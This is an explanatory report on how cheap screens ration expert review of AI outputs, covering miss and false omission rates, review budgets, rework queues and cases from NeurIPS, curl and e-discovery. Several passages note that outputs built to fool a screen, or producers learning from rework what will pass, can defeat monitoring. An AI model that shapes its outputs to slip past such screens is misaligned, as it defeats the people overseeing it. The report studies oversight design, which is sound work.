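# Rationing Expert Review of AI Outputs: Cheap Screens and What They Miss

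## Why experts cannot read everything AI produces

Tiered oversight means using a quick first check to decide which items a qualified person will read in full. Journal editors, grant agencies and scientific conferences have long worked this way because they receive more than their reviewers can read. AI systems have made the problem larger and spread it to new areas, because they write, or help write, papers, proofs, software and decisions faster than the number of people able to judge them can grow.

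In this report, an output is one item that an AI system produces and that may need checking, such as a paper, a proof, a code change or an action by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own). Expert review is a full reading by a person qualified to judge the output. A screen is an earlier check, by a person or a machine, that takes less effort and determines which outputs get that full reading. Each stage of checking is a tier. The review budget is the number of outputs the available experts can review, or the hours they can spend reading, in a given period.

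### The size of the shortage

In 2026, researchers submitted 30,709 papers to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, up from 21,575 in 2025 and 9,122 in 2021. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) estimate that reviewing the 2026 submissions took 184,000 expert hours, or 92 years of one researcher's working time. They multiply about 92,000 reviews, three per paper, by two hours, their working figure for a proper review. Reviewers who skim will spend less time, but every new submission still adds three reviews, and about three-quarters of the hours went to papers that the conference rejected.

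There is decent evidence that AI accounts for part of the rise in papers, although people sign them and submission counts don't measure how much of each one an AI wrote. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of more than two million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in which researchers who adopted language models raised their output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background. arXiv, a large preprint server, received roughly 9,900 papers in September 2016 and 40,400 in September 2026, according to *No. 028* (Torres, 2026). Submissions had doubled in the past two years, Gault (2026) reports in 404 Media, so the first doubling took about eight years and the second took two. Submissions still rose to 42,000 in October despite a new cap on submissions per person, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education,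 2026).

Outside research, the curl project has kept an unusually open record of its security reports. curl is free software for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations according to *The pressure* (2026), a post by its founder, Daniel Stenberg. Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) described a security team of seven that received three or four vulnerability reports a week and took from hours to several days to assess each one. By May 2026 the team was receiving more than one report a day, and over a few days that October it received about ten a day (*Daniel's week*, October 24, 2026). The flow is uneven, and one week in November brought only eight reports (*Daniel's week*, November 21, 2026). Two weeks later, with 19 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, the team put off another 25 AI findings until after its next release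 (*Daniel's week*, December 5, 2026).

Through 2025, the curl team's problem was that many reports described flaws that did not exist. LWN, a news site for Linux and free software, describes some simple screens the team tried. One was a form that asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Bans failed because a user could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat. Early in 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

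More capable AI does not by itself clear the queue of reports awaiting expert review. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented vulnerability reports have practically vanished since the spring of 2026, though all of the hundreds of reports that arrived in recent months involved AI to some extent. The workload still rose. A maintainer can dismiss a bad report quickly, but a plausible one takes hours or days. Stenberg makes the same point about higher quality reports in the slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026).

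The same slides quote figures from Contrast Security, a software security company. An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes of an engineer's time per finding, sorting them cost $128,000, before any fixes. A vendor has reasons to pick a striking example, and the half hour is a round number. But sorting cost about 400 times as much as the scan, so only a very large error would bring the two costs close together.

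Hiring more reviewers may only delay the shortage. Naito writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs and C is the reviewer time available. If V × L grows by a fixed percentage a year while C grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however much slack there was at the start. NeurIPS submissions grew by about 27% a year between 2021 and 2026. At that rate, a conference that doubled its reviewers overnight would be back to its original number of submissions per reviewer in just under three years. At the last year's growth rate of 42%, it would take two years.

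Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the assumption about capacity seems the easiest part to dispute. Conferences recruit reviewers from among their authors, so a growing field supplies some of its own reviewers, but not enough. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a count by ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, in which about a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no author who would review in return. curl has also gained a record number of new contributors, many of them helped by AI, but their work needs review too.

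When the load exceeds the review budget, the institution can't easily see the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 outputs a month contain 50 errors and reviewers catch 80% of them, so they find 40 and miss 10. Then the volume doubles, the staff stays the same, and the hurried reviewers catch only 60%, so they find 60 of 100 errors and miss 40. The institution counts 50% more errors caught, although four times as many now get through. Naito makes this argument in general terms and cites evidence from patent offices that hurried reviewers do worse. When promotions cut the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

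### Targets, misses and false alarms

If experts cannot read everything, someone has to decide what they are looking for. A target is an output that the experts want to find. In safety work this is a dangerous or flawed output, and in selection it is an outstanding one. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are targets. A miss is a target that the screen fails to pass to an expert, and the miss rate is the share of all targets that are missed. A false alarm is an output that reaches an expert but is not a target.

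For example, on November 5, 2026, curl's maintainers received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, a service in which the AI company Anthropic scans open-source code for security flaws, and assessed them all. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were real vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned of. With vulnerabilities as the target, the base rate was 5 in 45, or 11%, and the maintainers spent time on 40 false alarms.

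Suppose the maintainers had used Anthropic's severity ratings as a screen. Anthropic had rated one of the 45 findings medium and the other 44 low. If the maintainers had read only the medium one, they would have skipped 98% of the reports and met no false alarms, since that report was one of the five. They would also have missed the other four, a miss rate of 80%, though this would have done little harm because they judged all five to be of low severity. The screen would have looked perfect to the team, because nothing they could have observed in the course of their work would have revealed the misses.

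The base rate also depends on what counts as a target. If the maintainers had been looking for any real defect, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) would have qualified. They had also recently become stricter about what they call a vulnerability, which probably lowered the 11% figure. In April, before that change, 15% to 16% of all incoming reports proved valid, according to Stenberg's post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

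### Safety screens and selection screens

A safety screen looks for bad outputs, and its serious error is to let one through. An editor choosing which manuscripts to send to referees is running a selection screen, which looks for good outputs, so the serious error is to reject a good one.

curl has had something close to a safety screen since October 26, 2026. Under the rules in Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, people who find a flaw of low or medium severity report it in public, and only high or critical ones go through a private channel. The error to fear is a grave flaw in the public pile, where attackers can read about it before a fix exists. Stenberg considers this unlikely, because reporters almost never understate what they have found, and the team could quickly place over 90% of past submissions below high. That may well be right, but the team has had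 few chances to find out. As of May 2026 it had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023.

Most of the measured evidence about screens comes from selecting good work, because journals, funders and conferences keep records of what they rejected. The arithmetic applies fully to safety, since the same equations describe a screen that ranks outputs by a noisy signal and passes on the top tenth, whether the signal indicates brilliance or danger. Findings about hurried human readers probably apply in part, because someone with ten minutes to read a long paper is in a similar position to someone with ten minutes to read a long log of an agent's actions.

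NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives, while dangerous AI outputs may be one in thousands or rarer, so a screen's good record at selecting papers is weak evidence that it would catch dangerous outputs. Researchers also try to make a good paper's merits visible, whereas a person or AI that produces a harmful output on purpose would want to hide it from the screen. This difference alone makes results from paper selection look optimistic as a guide to safety. Mistakes in selecting papers are also easier to trace. A good paper that one journal rejects can appear in another, where somebody can count it, and much of the loss is delay. A harmful action that a monitor misses may do its damage before anyone notices, and perhaps nobody will ever connect the damage with the action.

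### What happens to the outputs no expert reads

How serious a miss is depends on what happens to the outputs that the screen does not pass on to an expert. In monitoring, the screen flags a few of an AI agent's actions for a person to review, and the rest go ahead.

arXiv is a slower version of the same arrangement. Moderators check what comes in, but no referee does, and papers appear with whatever errors they contain. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger, gives some idea of how many. Gehrunger and colleagues had an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and search for explicit counterexamples. In 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026 the model reported major errors, meaning that a central claim needs reworking, in about 6%. In 137 papers from August and September 2026 the share was 1.5%,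 which is two papers. Gehrunger thinks it likely that some authors had begun to run such checks themselves before posting, but adds that a model may have a harder time finding errors in arguments that an AI wrote. Nor can a search for counterexamples expose a bad proof of a true theorem, so the share of papers with a serious flaw of some kind may be higher.

Elsewhere, outputs are discarded unread. A desk rejection is an editor's decision to turn down a manuscript without sending it to referees, normally because it looks weak or does not suit the journal. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a rejection letter that gives neither reason. The journal wrote that submissions had risen dramatically and "our current reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace", so it could not consider the paper. A journal that rejects papers on those grounds has no useful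 screen, because it discards good and bad papers in the same proportion as they arrive.

An output can also go back to its producer for rework. In an automated workflow, one AI model judges another's draft and returns it with comments until the draft passes, and a person may see only the final version. Arbuzov and colleagues propose something similar for conferences, an AI gate that would return about a fifth of submissions with a report that authors can act on, though they have tried it only in simulation. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, a milder version already in use, gives authors comments before the deadline that reviewers never see. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that at ICML, another large machine-learning conference, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had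 found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Authors who found it useful may have been more likely to answer the survey. Even so, rework lets authors fix a gap in a good paper that a desk rejection would have excluded. But somebody has to screen the new version, and by then the producer has read the comments and knows better what will pass.

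## How a cheap screen spends a fixed review budget

Suppose an organisation's AI systems produce 10,000 outputs a week, 200 of them seriously flawed, and its experts have time to read 500. The base rate of serious flaws is 2%, and the review budget covers 5% of outputs. The same arithmetic works with other numbers.

If the experts pick 500 outputs at random, they will see about 10 of the 200 flawed ones. A cheap screen that flags 80% of flawed outputs and 3.5% of sound ones would instead send them 160 flawed outputs and 343 sound ones, a total of 503, just over the review budget.

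| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to experts | 160 | 343 | 503 |
| Set aside unread | 40 | 9,457 | 9,497 |
| All outputs | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Nearly a third of the outputs the experts read are now flawed, compared with one in fifty before. If the experts recognise 90% of these flawed outputs, they catch 144 and miss 16. Another 40 never reached them, so 56 get through in total, compared with 191 if the experts had read outputs at random.

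Multiplying the two stages' rates, 80% and 90%, gives the share of flawed outputs that the whole system catches, which is 72%. Lawyers have used the same calculation for years in electronic discovery, the search of a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, work through a case with a keyword search, then a machine classifier, then a human reviewer. If each stage finds 70% of the relevant documents that reach it, the three together find 34%. At 85% each, they find 61%.

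The multiplication is right only if the experts' 90% applies to the outputs the screen sends them. A screen probably catches blatant flaws more often than subtle ones, so experts may do better on those outputs than on a fair sample of all 200. Multiplying the screen's catch rate by the experts' score on a general test could then make the system look somewhat worse than it is.

### Miss rate and false omission rate

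The screen misses 40 of the 200 flawed outputs, so its miss rate is 20%. Nobody reads the 9,497 outputs that the screen did not pass on, and the 40 flawed ones make up only 0.42% of them. This share is called the false omission rate.

The screen misses one flaw in five, even though more than 99.5% of the outputs it sets aside are sound. Someone selling the screen could truthfully quote the second figure, and most buyers would take it to mean that the screen misses almost nothing.

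The false omission rate looks low mostly because few outputs are flawed. Only 2% are flawed here, so even a useless screen would have a false omission rate of about 2%. If only 20 of the 10,000 outputs were flawed, the same screen would have a false omission rate of 0.04% and would still miss a fifth of them. The share of flawed outputs missed is the false omission rate multiplied by the number of outputs set aside, divided by the total number of flawed outputs. With 200 flawed outputs, that is 0.42% × 9,497 ÷ 200, or 20%. Without those two counts, readers can learn very little about a screen from its false omission rate.

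Lawyers call the false omission rate "elusion". Grossman and Cormack point out that if 1% of a collection is relevant, a review that finds nothing has an elusion of 1%. In a 2023 patent dispute over portable neck fans, summarised by the law firm Sidley, the plaintiff sampled 2,397 of the documents it had set aside and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. But the pile held about 660,000 documents, so that rate implied that about 530 relevant ones had been left behind. A further search of the pile found 28 relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample, and the special master overseeing the dispute took this as a reason to doubt the 0.08%. That seems a weaker argument than the estimated 530 missed documents, because the sample covered fewer than one document in 250 and would usually contain none of any particular 28.

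The false omission rate also leaves out the experts' own mistakes. In the running example, a random check of the unread pile could find any of the 40 flawed outputs in it, but none of the 16 that experts read and wrongly cleared. A June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave had a similar problem. According to Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, the study used 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid maker Mallinckrodt, and in one of its two reviews a learning program chose documents for a team of 24 people to read. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, describes the check that followed. A sample of the program's discards contained nothing relevant, so the software reported that it had found 100% of the relevant documents. Then an expert who didn't know how the review had sorted the documents read a random sample of the whole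 collection. By that measure, the review had found 64% of the relevant documents. The team had marked many relevant documents as irrelevant, and the program had learned from those labels.

People who rely on a screen also tend to overrate it. In a 1985 experiment that Grossman and Cormack recount, lawyers and paralegals searched the files on a train accident until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had only 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, so the search probably seemed to be going well.

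### Ten times the volume

Suppose the AI systems now produce 100,000 outputs a week, 2,000 of them flawed, and the experts still read 500. Even if the screen ranked every flawed output ahead of every sound one, the experts would read only a quarter of the flawed outputs. They would catch 450, and no improvement to the screen could raise that number.

The result is much worse with the original screen, which flags 1,600 flawed outputs and 3,430 sound ones, ten times what the experts can read. If they read a random tenth of these, they catch 144 flawed outputs. They read and catch as many as before, so their week looks the same to them, but the number of flawed outputs released has risen from 56 to 1,856.

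When more outputs need review than the budget covers, the lowest possible miss rate is 1 minus the fraction of those outputs that can be reviewed. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ways of ranking AI answers for review, with 360 wrong answers and a budget of 144 reviews. At least 60% of the wrong answers therefore had to go unread, and two quite different rankings missed 60.5% and 60.0%. This close to the minimum, miss rates hardly distinguish good rankings, so it is more useful to compare which wrong answers the experts reach.

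### When the scores are noisy

Most screens give each output a score, and the organisation chooses how far down the list its experts read. The standard model of this treats true quality and the screen's score as two bell curves with some correlation r between them. In units of standard deviations,

score = r × quality + √(1 − r²) × noise,

where the noise is independent of quality. If r is 1 the score is perfect, and if r is 0 the screen is a lottery. "Quality" can stand for brilliance or for danger.

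Suppose the experts want the best 1% of outputs and the screen keeps the top-scoring 20%. We use two values of r, 0.54 and 0.78, which are explained in the later sections on grant panels and whole tiered systems. An output at the edge of the best 1% is 2.33 standard deviations above average in quality. With r at 0.54, its score will on average be 0.54 × 2.33, or 1.26. The cut for the top 20% is at 0.84, and the noise term also has a standard deviation of 0.84. The output's average score is therefore half a standard deviation of noise above the cut, so it passes 69% of the time. Better outputs pass more often, and the average over the whole best 1% is 76%. With r at 0.78, that average rises to 97%.

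| Share of outputs the screen keeps | Best 1% kept, r = 0 | Best 1% kept, r = 0.54 | Best 1% kept, r = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 74% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 88% |
| 20% | 20% | 76% | 97% |

The best 1% of 10,000 outputs is 100 outputs. A screen that keeps 20% of the outputs loses 24 of those 100 at the lower correlation and 3 at the higher one, but it leaves experts with 2,000 outputs to read, four times the budget in the running example. If the screen keeps only the 5% that the experts can read, it loses 60 at the lower correlation and 26 at the higher one.

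Having experts read more outputs can make up for a weaker screen. The weaker screen with 2,000 expert readings keeps about as many of the best outputs as the stronger one with 500. An organisation with the weaker screen could therefore get about the same result by quadrupling its experts' hours as by switching to the stronger screen, and it can compare what each would cost.

Under the same model, the running example assumes a fairly good screen. If the 200 flawed outputs are the worst 2% on some scale of severity, a screen that sends 5% of outputs to reviewers would catch 35% of the flawed ones if its scores had a correlation of 0.54 with severity, and 64% at 0.78. To catch 80%, it would need a correlation of about 0.88. Some cheap screens have higher reported catch rates. In *Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a small decision model checked the work of AI agents and sent only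 doubtful items to a more expensive language model. It flagged 91% to 95% of the errors that the researchers had planted. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and estimating the review workload also requires the rate at which the screen flags sound work.

The model's weakest assumption is probably that the score tracks quality as well at the extremes as in the middle. A correlation calculated over all outputs mostly reflects ordinary ones. It may not hold for very unusual work, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for outputs built to fool the screen.

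### Which outputs deserve the expert's hour

So far the experts have read the outputs that the screen scored highest. They could instead read those whose scores are least certain, or those that would do the most damage if wrong. Each policy is right under some conditions.

Let p be the probability that an output is flawed, given all the information available to the screen. Let L be the loss from releasing a flawed output, and K the loss from blocking a sound one. Without a review, releasing the output has an expected loss of p × L, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × K. A sensible organisation chooses the option with the smaller expected loss. An expert who always judged correctly would eliminate that loss, so the review is worth the smaller of p × L and (1 − p) × K.

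A review is worth the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by the loss it avoids when it does. If the organisation would otherwise release the output, the review changes the decision when the output is flawed (probability p) and saves L. If the organisation would otherwise block it, the review changes the decision when the output is sound and saves K. A review by an expert who recognises only 90% of flaws is worth 0.9 × p × L in the first case, ignoring sound outputs that the expert wrongly blocks. When reading times differ, the value of each review is divided by its reading time.

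Reading the highest scores first is right if every unread output is used anyway and all errors do about the same damage, because then outputs differ only in p, the chance of a flaw. In the running example, a flagged output has a 32% chance of being flawed and an unflagged one 0.42%, so a flagged output is about 75 times as likely to be flawed. An expert hour is therefore better spent on an unflagged output only if a flaw there would do more than about 75 times the damage, or if the purpose is to audit the screen.

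Reviewing the most uncertain outputs first makes sense when the organisation releases low-scoring outputs and blocks high-scoring ones without review. Let p be the probability that an output is flawed, K the loss from blocking a sound output, and L the loss from releasing a flawed one. A review is then worth most where releasing and blocking have equal expected losses, at p = K ÷ (K + L). That is 50% only if the two errors are equally bad. If releasing a flawed output is nine times as bad as blocking a sound one, the peak is at 10%. A review there is worth 0.9 K, compared with 0.5 K at 50% and only 0.1 K at 90%. An organisation in that position would waste much of its experts' time by sending them outputs with a p near 50%.

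Reading first the outputs whose errors would cost the most is right if the probability of error, p, is about the same for all outputs or nobody can estimate it. It is often a reasonable approach even when p varies, because costs can vary by a much larger factor. For example, a 2% chance of a $100,000 error makes a review worth $2,000, while a 30% chance of a $1,000 error makes it worth $300.

### Testing the rule

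The rule is a case of a general result about the value of information. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a version for people who review an AI model's decisions. The value of consulting a reviewer equals the expected regret of keeping the model's choice after hearing from the reviewer. If nothing the reviewer might say would change the action, the review has no value, however much the reviewer knows.

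The researchers tested this on 500 chest X-rays, using a model that gives the probability of each of five conditions and five radiologists who had read the same images. For each radiologist, the majority opinion of the other four served as the correct answer. The researchers then varied the weight given to each kind of error and compared ways of choosing which X-rays the radiologist should review. When both kinds of error had equal weight and the radiologist could review 10% of the images, choosing the model's most uncertain cases and choosing those nearest the decision threshold gave the same gain, 0.074 per image, where a correct call scores 1. Choosing at random gave 0.039. When correctly finding disease scored five times as much as correctly ruling it out, the threshold moved to a probability of one in six. Choosing cases near the threshold then gained 0.097, while choosing the most uncertain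 ones gained 0.077. These results match the derivation's predictions.

Their own score, which also estimates what the radiologist is likely to say, did better with equal costs (0.088) but only a little better with unequal ones (0.100). Ranking cases by how much the radiologist would improve the model's predictions did worse than either, at 0.046 and 0.061. When the costs were reversed, so that a correct all-clear was worth five times as much, it hardly mattered which images the radiologist saw. Of the tenth of cases where model and radiologist disagreed most, 97% had no estimated value for the decision, because the disagreement was too small to change what the system would do. These results come from five readers and one set of images, so the 25 combinations of reader and condition are not fully independent.

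Park and colleagues also consider whether the reviewer can fix the error. They rank answers by the probability of an error, multiplied by how easy it is to fix and by its impact, then divided by the cost of the review. Their 720 test answers came from financial tables and scientific claims, and the researchers had introduced errors into half of them. When a fifth of the answers could be reviewed, their ranking selected about 102 wrong answers that could be repaired from the available evidence, compared with about 43 when ranking by risk alone.

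The test is artificial and favors the ranking. The researchers set by hand how easy each type of error is to fix, and their measure of success counts only errors of types that have a clear repair. The ranking's advantage disappeared when they raised the assumptions behind the fixability scores by 0.2. More seriously for safety work, the ranking left more of the severe errors unread, since these tended to be harder to fix. The measure also gives no credit for blocking a bad answer. Where experts can stop an output without knowing how to repair it, fixability should probably be dropped from the formula.

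Choosing what to review also helps less when the items differ little. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) study a related problem, where people label some items to correct an AI's estimates across several tasks. Their method learns during labelling which tasks most need human labels. It matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels in one comparison and 4.5% fewer in another. These savings are useful but small compared with the gain from the screen in the running example, which makes each reading 16 times as likely to find a flaw.

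### Choosing which parts of a paper a human should judge

An expert with limited time can also review only some aspects of an output. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) breaks the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity, and whether the evidence supports the claims. A cheap language model scores all ten, and a person judges only a few. A statistical model then combines the AI's scores with the human judgments to predict the average score the paper's reviewers gave it.

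To pick the aspects, they start from the part of the human judgment that the AI's scores can't predict. Call this the residual. The value of asking a person about one aspect is then

(weight of the residual in predicting the final score)² × (variance of the residual).

The variance is large when human opinions on an aspect differ from paper to paper and the AI's scores don't track those differences. The weight is large when the differences matter for the final score. The statistical model can correct for an AI that rates every paper's clarity two points too high by subtracting the two points. But if the AI gives nearly every paper the same mark for originality, a human reviewer can add a lot of information. Under the study's assumptions (squared error, a linear model, and the same aspects for every paper), this rule is the best possible for a single aspect, and it has an extended version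 for groups of aspects.

The researchers applied it to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR in 2019 and 2021, using three inexpensive models. GPT-5-mini judged papers poorly on its own. When asked directly for a score from 1 to 10, it was off by 1.87 points on average, and it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers the conference had rejected. Its scores on the ten aspects were more useful once a statistical model had learned how to weight them.

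| What the prediction uses (GPT-5-mini, linear model) | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| AI scores only | 0.711 |
| AI scores + 3 human aspects chosen at random | 0.551 |
| AI scores + 3 with the largest expected AI–human disagreement | 0.545 |
| AI scores + 3 chosen by weight alone | 0.564 |
| AI scores + 3 chosen by the rule | 0.475 |
| All 10 human aspects, no AI | 0.481 |

With one AI model, human judgments of three aspects plus the AI's scores did as well as human judgments of all ten aspects alone. With the other two models, the combination came within 0.013 points of the ten-aspect result. The combination also separated accepted from rejected papers about as well as the full set of human judgments. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, it scored 0.87 to 0.91, compared with 0.86 to 0.88 for all ten human aspects and 0.67 to 0.81 for the AI alone.

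The two plausible shortcuts did badly. Sending people to the aspects where they would probably disagree most with the AI was hardly better than choosing at random, because a disagreement can be large without affecting the outcome. Shah and colleagues found the same weakness in the X-rays. Choosing by weight alone was often worse than random, perhaps because human opinions hardly vary on some aspects with large weights.

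When the rule had three aspects to choose, it picked the same ones every time: claims and evidence, originality, and significance. An editor who had guessed those three from experience would have done just as well without statistics. Versions that chose different aspects for different papers did slightly worse, so in this setting the method effectively finds a good fixed checklist.

There are reasons to discount the headline result. The researchers had a language model extract the human judgments from existing reviews instead of asking reviewers about three aspects, and the same reviews supplied the scores to be predicted. A reviewer who has settled on a low score will write about the claims and the originality accordingly. In a stricter test, the judgments came from one reviewer and the target was the average score of the others. Two aspects still gave 86% to 94% of the improvement that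 all ten gave over the AI alone, but that full improvement was now only 0.016 to 0.043 points, on errors of about 0.8, so there was little human information to ration.

Judging three aspects out of ten takes more than three-tenths of the time, because a reviewer still has to read the paper. Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved. They also predict the scores reviewers gave rather than whether the paper is correct, so a rule that predicts those scores well will reproduce whatever reviewers habitually overlook.

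The rule never selected ethics and societal impact. Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it, so human judgments on it barely varied, and the formula therefore gave it almost no value. The formula also ignores how serious an error is, so a rare ethical problem with grave consequences counts no more than a rare quibble about notation. Tan and colleagues recommend that the institution name such aspects in advance and always have a person judge them, whatever the rule selects. In their data, this took one extra human judgment per paper and changed the average error by at most 0.007 points.

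## Queues, rework and limits on submission

The calculations so far treat a week's outputs as a single batch that the screen sorts once. In practice, outputs keep arriving, and many rejected ones come back revised. Even an accurate screen can therefore slow the whole process, because someone has to redo and recheck each sound output it rejects by mistake.

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, work out when this happens. They model an organisation in which a person must approve every AI output before release. AI workers produce outputs, AI judges (language models acting as the screen) check them, and human reviewers make the final decision. Each group has limited capacity. The organisation sends each finished output either to a judge or straight to a reviewer, and either can return it to the workers for another try. A task ends when a reviewer approves it or the customer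 gives up waiting for a worker. The organisation aims to complete as many tasks as possible.

In the previous section's example, the organisation released whatever the screen did not flag. Here a person reads everything before release, so a bad screen wastes time but lets nothing harmful out.

In Lin and Zhang's main example, 30% of the workers' outputs are wrong. The judges return 10% of the correct outputs and pass 20% of the wrong ones. Of 100 outputs, they pass 63 correct and 6 wrong ones and return the other 31, 7 of which are correct. This raises the share of correct outputs among those the reviewers read from 70% to 91%.

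A judge raises the share of correct outputs among those it passes if it passes correct outputs even slightly more often than wrong ones. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) cites an experiment in which referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Judges with those error rates would raise the share only from 70% to 74%, and would return nearly two-thirds of all outputs.

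### When to use the screen and when to bypass it

Suppose the workers in this example can produce 100 outputs an hour, the judges can check 90, and each human reviewer can read 10. The best use of the judges depends on the number of reviewers.

| Reviews possible per hour | Outputs screened, best policy | Outputs sent straight to reviewers | Tasks completed, best policy | Completed if judges screen all they can | Completed with no screen |
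|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72 | 0 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 35 |
| 70 | 90 | 8 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 49 |
| 80 | 65 | 35 | 65.5 | 63.7 | 56 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 63.7 | 70 |

When the reviewers can do only 50 reviews an hour, they are the bottleneck, so the judges should screen everything. Without judges, the reviewers would read 50 outputs an hour and approve 35. With judges, the workers produce 72 outputs, the judges pass 50, and the reviewers approve about 46. The judges also return five correct outputs an hour, but the workers have time to redo them.

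If reviewers can read more than 62 outputs an hour, the judges cannot supply enough screened outputs to keep them busy. The organisation should then run the judges at full capacity and send the remaining outputs straight to reviewers.

When reviewers can complete more than 72 reviews an hour, the workers become the bottleneck, so redoing a correct output takes the place of new work. The organisation should then screen only enough outputs to bring the load down to what the reviewers can read, even if some judges sit idle. At 80 reviews an hour, that means screening 65 outputs. Screening 90 would leave reviewers with spare time and reduce the number of tasks completed.

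At 100 reviews an hour, the reviewers can read everything the workers produce, so the organisation should bypass the judges. Screening 90 outputs an hour would gain nothing and would send back about six correct ones.

In this example, too much screening reduces the number of completed tasks by at most 9%, while having no screen when reviewers are scarcest reduces it by 23%. The ordinary advice to screen everything therefore holds for an organisation whose AI systems produce far more than its experts can read. Lin and Zhang also show that there is no reason to hold back the judges if the workers have enough spare capacity. Holding them back matters mainly where each attempt takes a lot of time or money, such as a long experiment, or where the organisation can't buy more computing power.

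### Which tasks to screen

The judges may be strict on one type of task and lenient on another. In Lin and Zhang's example, 30% of outputs are wrong for each type.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs returned by mistake | 5% | 15% |
| Wrong outputs passed | 40% | 10% |
| Share of passed outputs that are correct | 85% | 95% |
| Share of returned outputs that were correct | 16% | 28% |

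When reviewers are scarce, the judges should spend their time on the tasks they judge strictly, because 95% of the reviewers' readings will then end in a completed task. When workers are scarce, the judges should focus on the tasks they judge leniently. The only reason to screen is then to reduce the reviewers' load, and each returned output reduces it by one whichever type of task it comes from, but fewer of the outputs returned from leniently judged tasks were correct. In intermediate cases, the judges should divide their time between the two types.

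Lin and Zhang also consider reviewer comments that improve the second attempt. If judges and reviewers are fully occupied but workers are not, judges should normally screen first attempts before second ones. If the comments halve the error rate, this order can reverse only when more than 73% of first attempts are wrong.

### Errors that get through on a later try

The model's most doubtful assumptions are that human reviewers never make mistakes and that each new attempt has the same chance of being right. If the organisation stopped using reviewers and released whatever the judges passed, 6 of every 100 tasks would have ended in a wrong output after one round. The judges would send 31 back for another attempt, and once all 100 had passed, 8.7 would have ended in a wrong output.

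The result is much worse for a task that the AI always gets wrong. If the judge has an independent 20% chance of passing each attempt, a wrong output will get through within three attempts 49% of the time and within ten attempts 89% of the time. A miss rate measured on single outputs therefore understates the share of bad tasks that eventually pass, unless the organisation limits the number of attempts or the judge makes the same decision each time.

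### How delay grows near capacity

Lin and Zhang count completed tasks, but a queue also has a cost in waiting time. Bichler and Gopal, whose main subject is academic journals, use a standard formula for a single queue:

T = 1 ÷ (μ − M),

where M is the number of papers that reach human review in a period, μ is the number the reviewers can process, and T is the average time a paper spends in review, including the wait. Suppose a journal can process 100 papers in a 30-day month.

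| Papers arriving per month | Load | Average time in review |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 1.5 days |
| 95 | 95% | 6 days |
| 99 | 99% | 30 days |

Between the last two rows, arrivals rise by 4% and the delay becomes five times as long. A queue forms even below full capacity because papers arrive unevenly and some take longer to review. Reviewers can't save the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one, and as the load approaches 100% they have less spare time to catch up. At 100 papers a month or more, the backlog and the average delay keep growing.

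Near capacity, even a crude screen can therefore shorten delays a great deal. If it removes 5 of the 99 papers, the average time in review falls from 30 days to 5. These exact figures are not forecasts, because real journals have many referees working in parallel. Bichler and Gopal rely only on the general pattern that delay rises more and more steeply as spare capacity shrinks.

A conference with a fixed decision date can't let the delay grow when submissions rise, so its reviewers have to spend less time on each paper. In the same model, if submissions double from 95 to 190 and the time in review must stay at six days, the effort per paper falls to 51% of what it was.

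Better screening may also fail to shorten the queue if submissions keep rising. Suppose the 95 papers include 50 genuine contributions, 20 with technical flaws, and 25 that are correct but trivial. A screen that catches 90% of the flawed papers leaves 77 for the reviewers and cuts the average time from six days to 1.3. If AI then doubles the number of trivial papers, 102 reach the reviewers and the backlog grows without limit. Bichler and Gopal show that AI shortens review only if it frees more capacity than the extra submissions take up.

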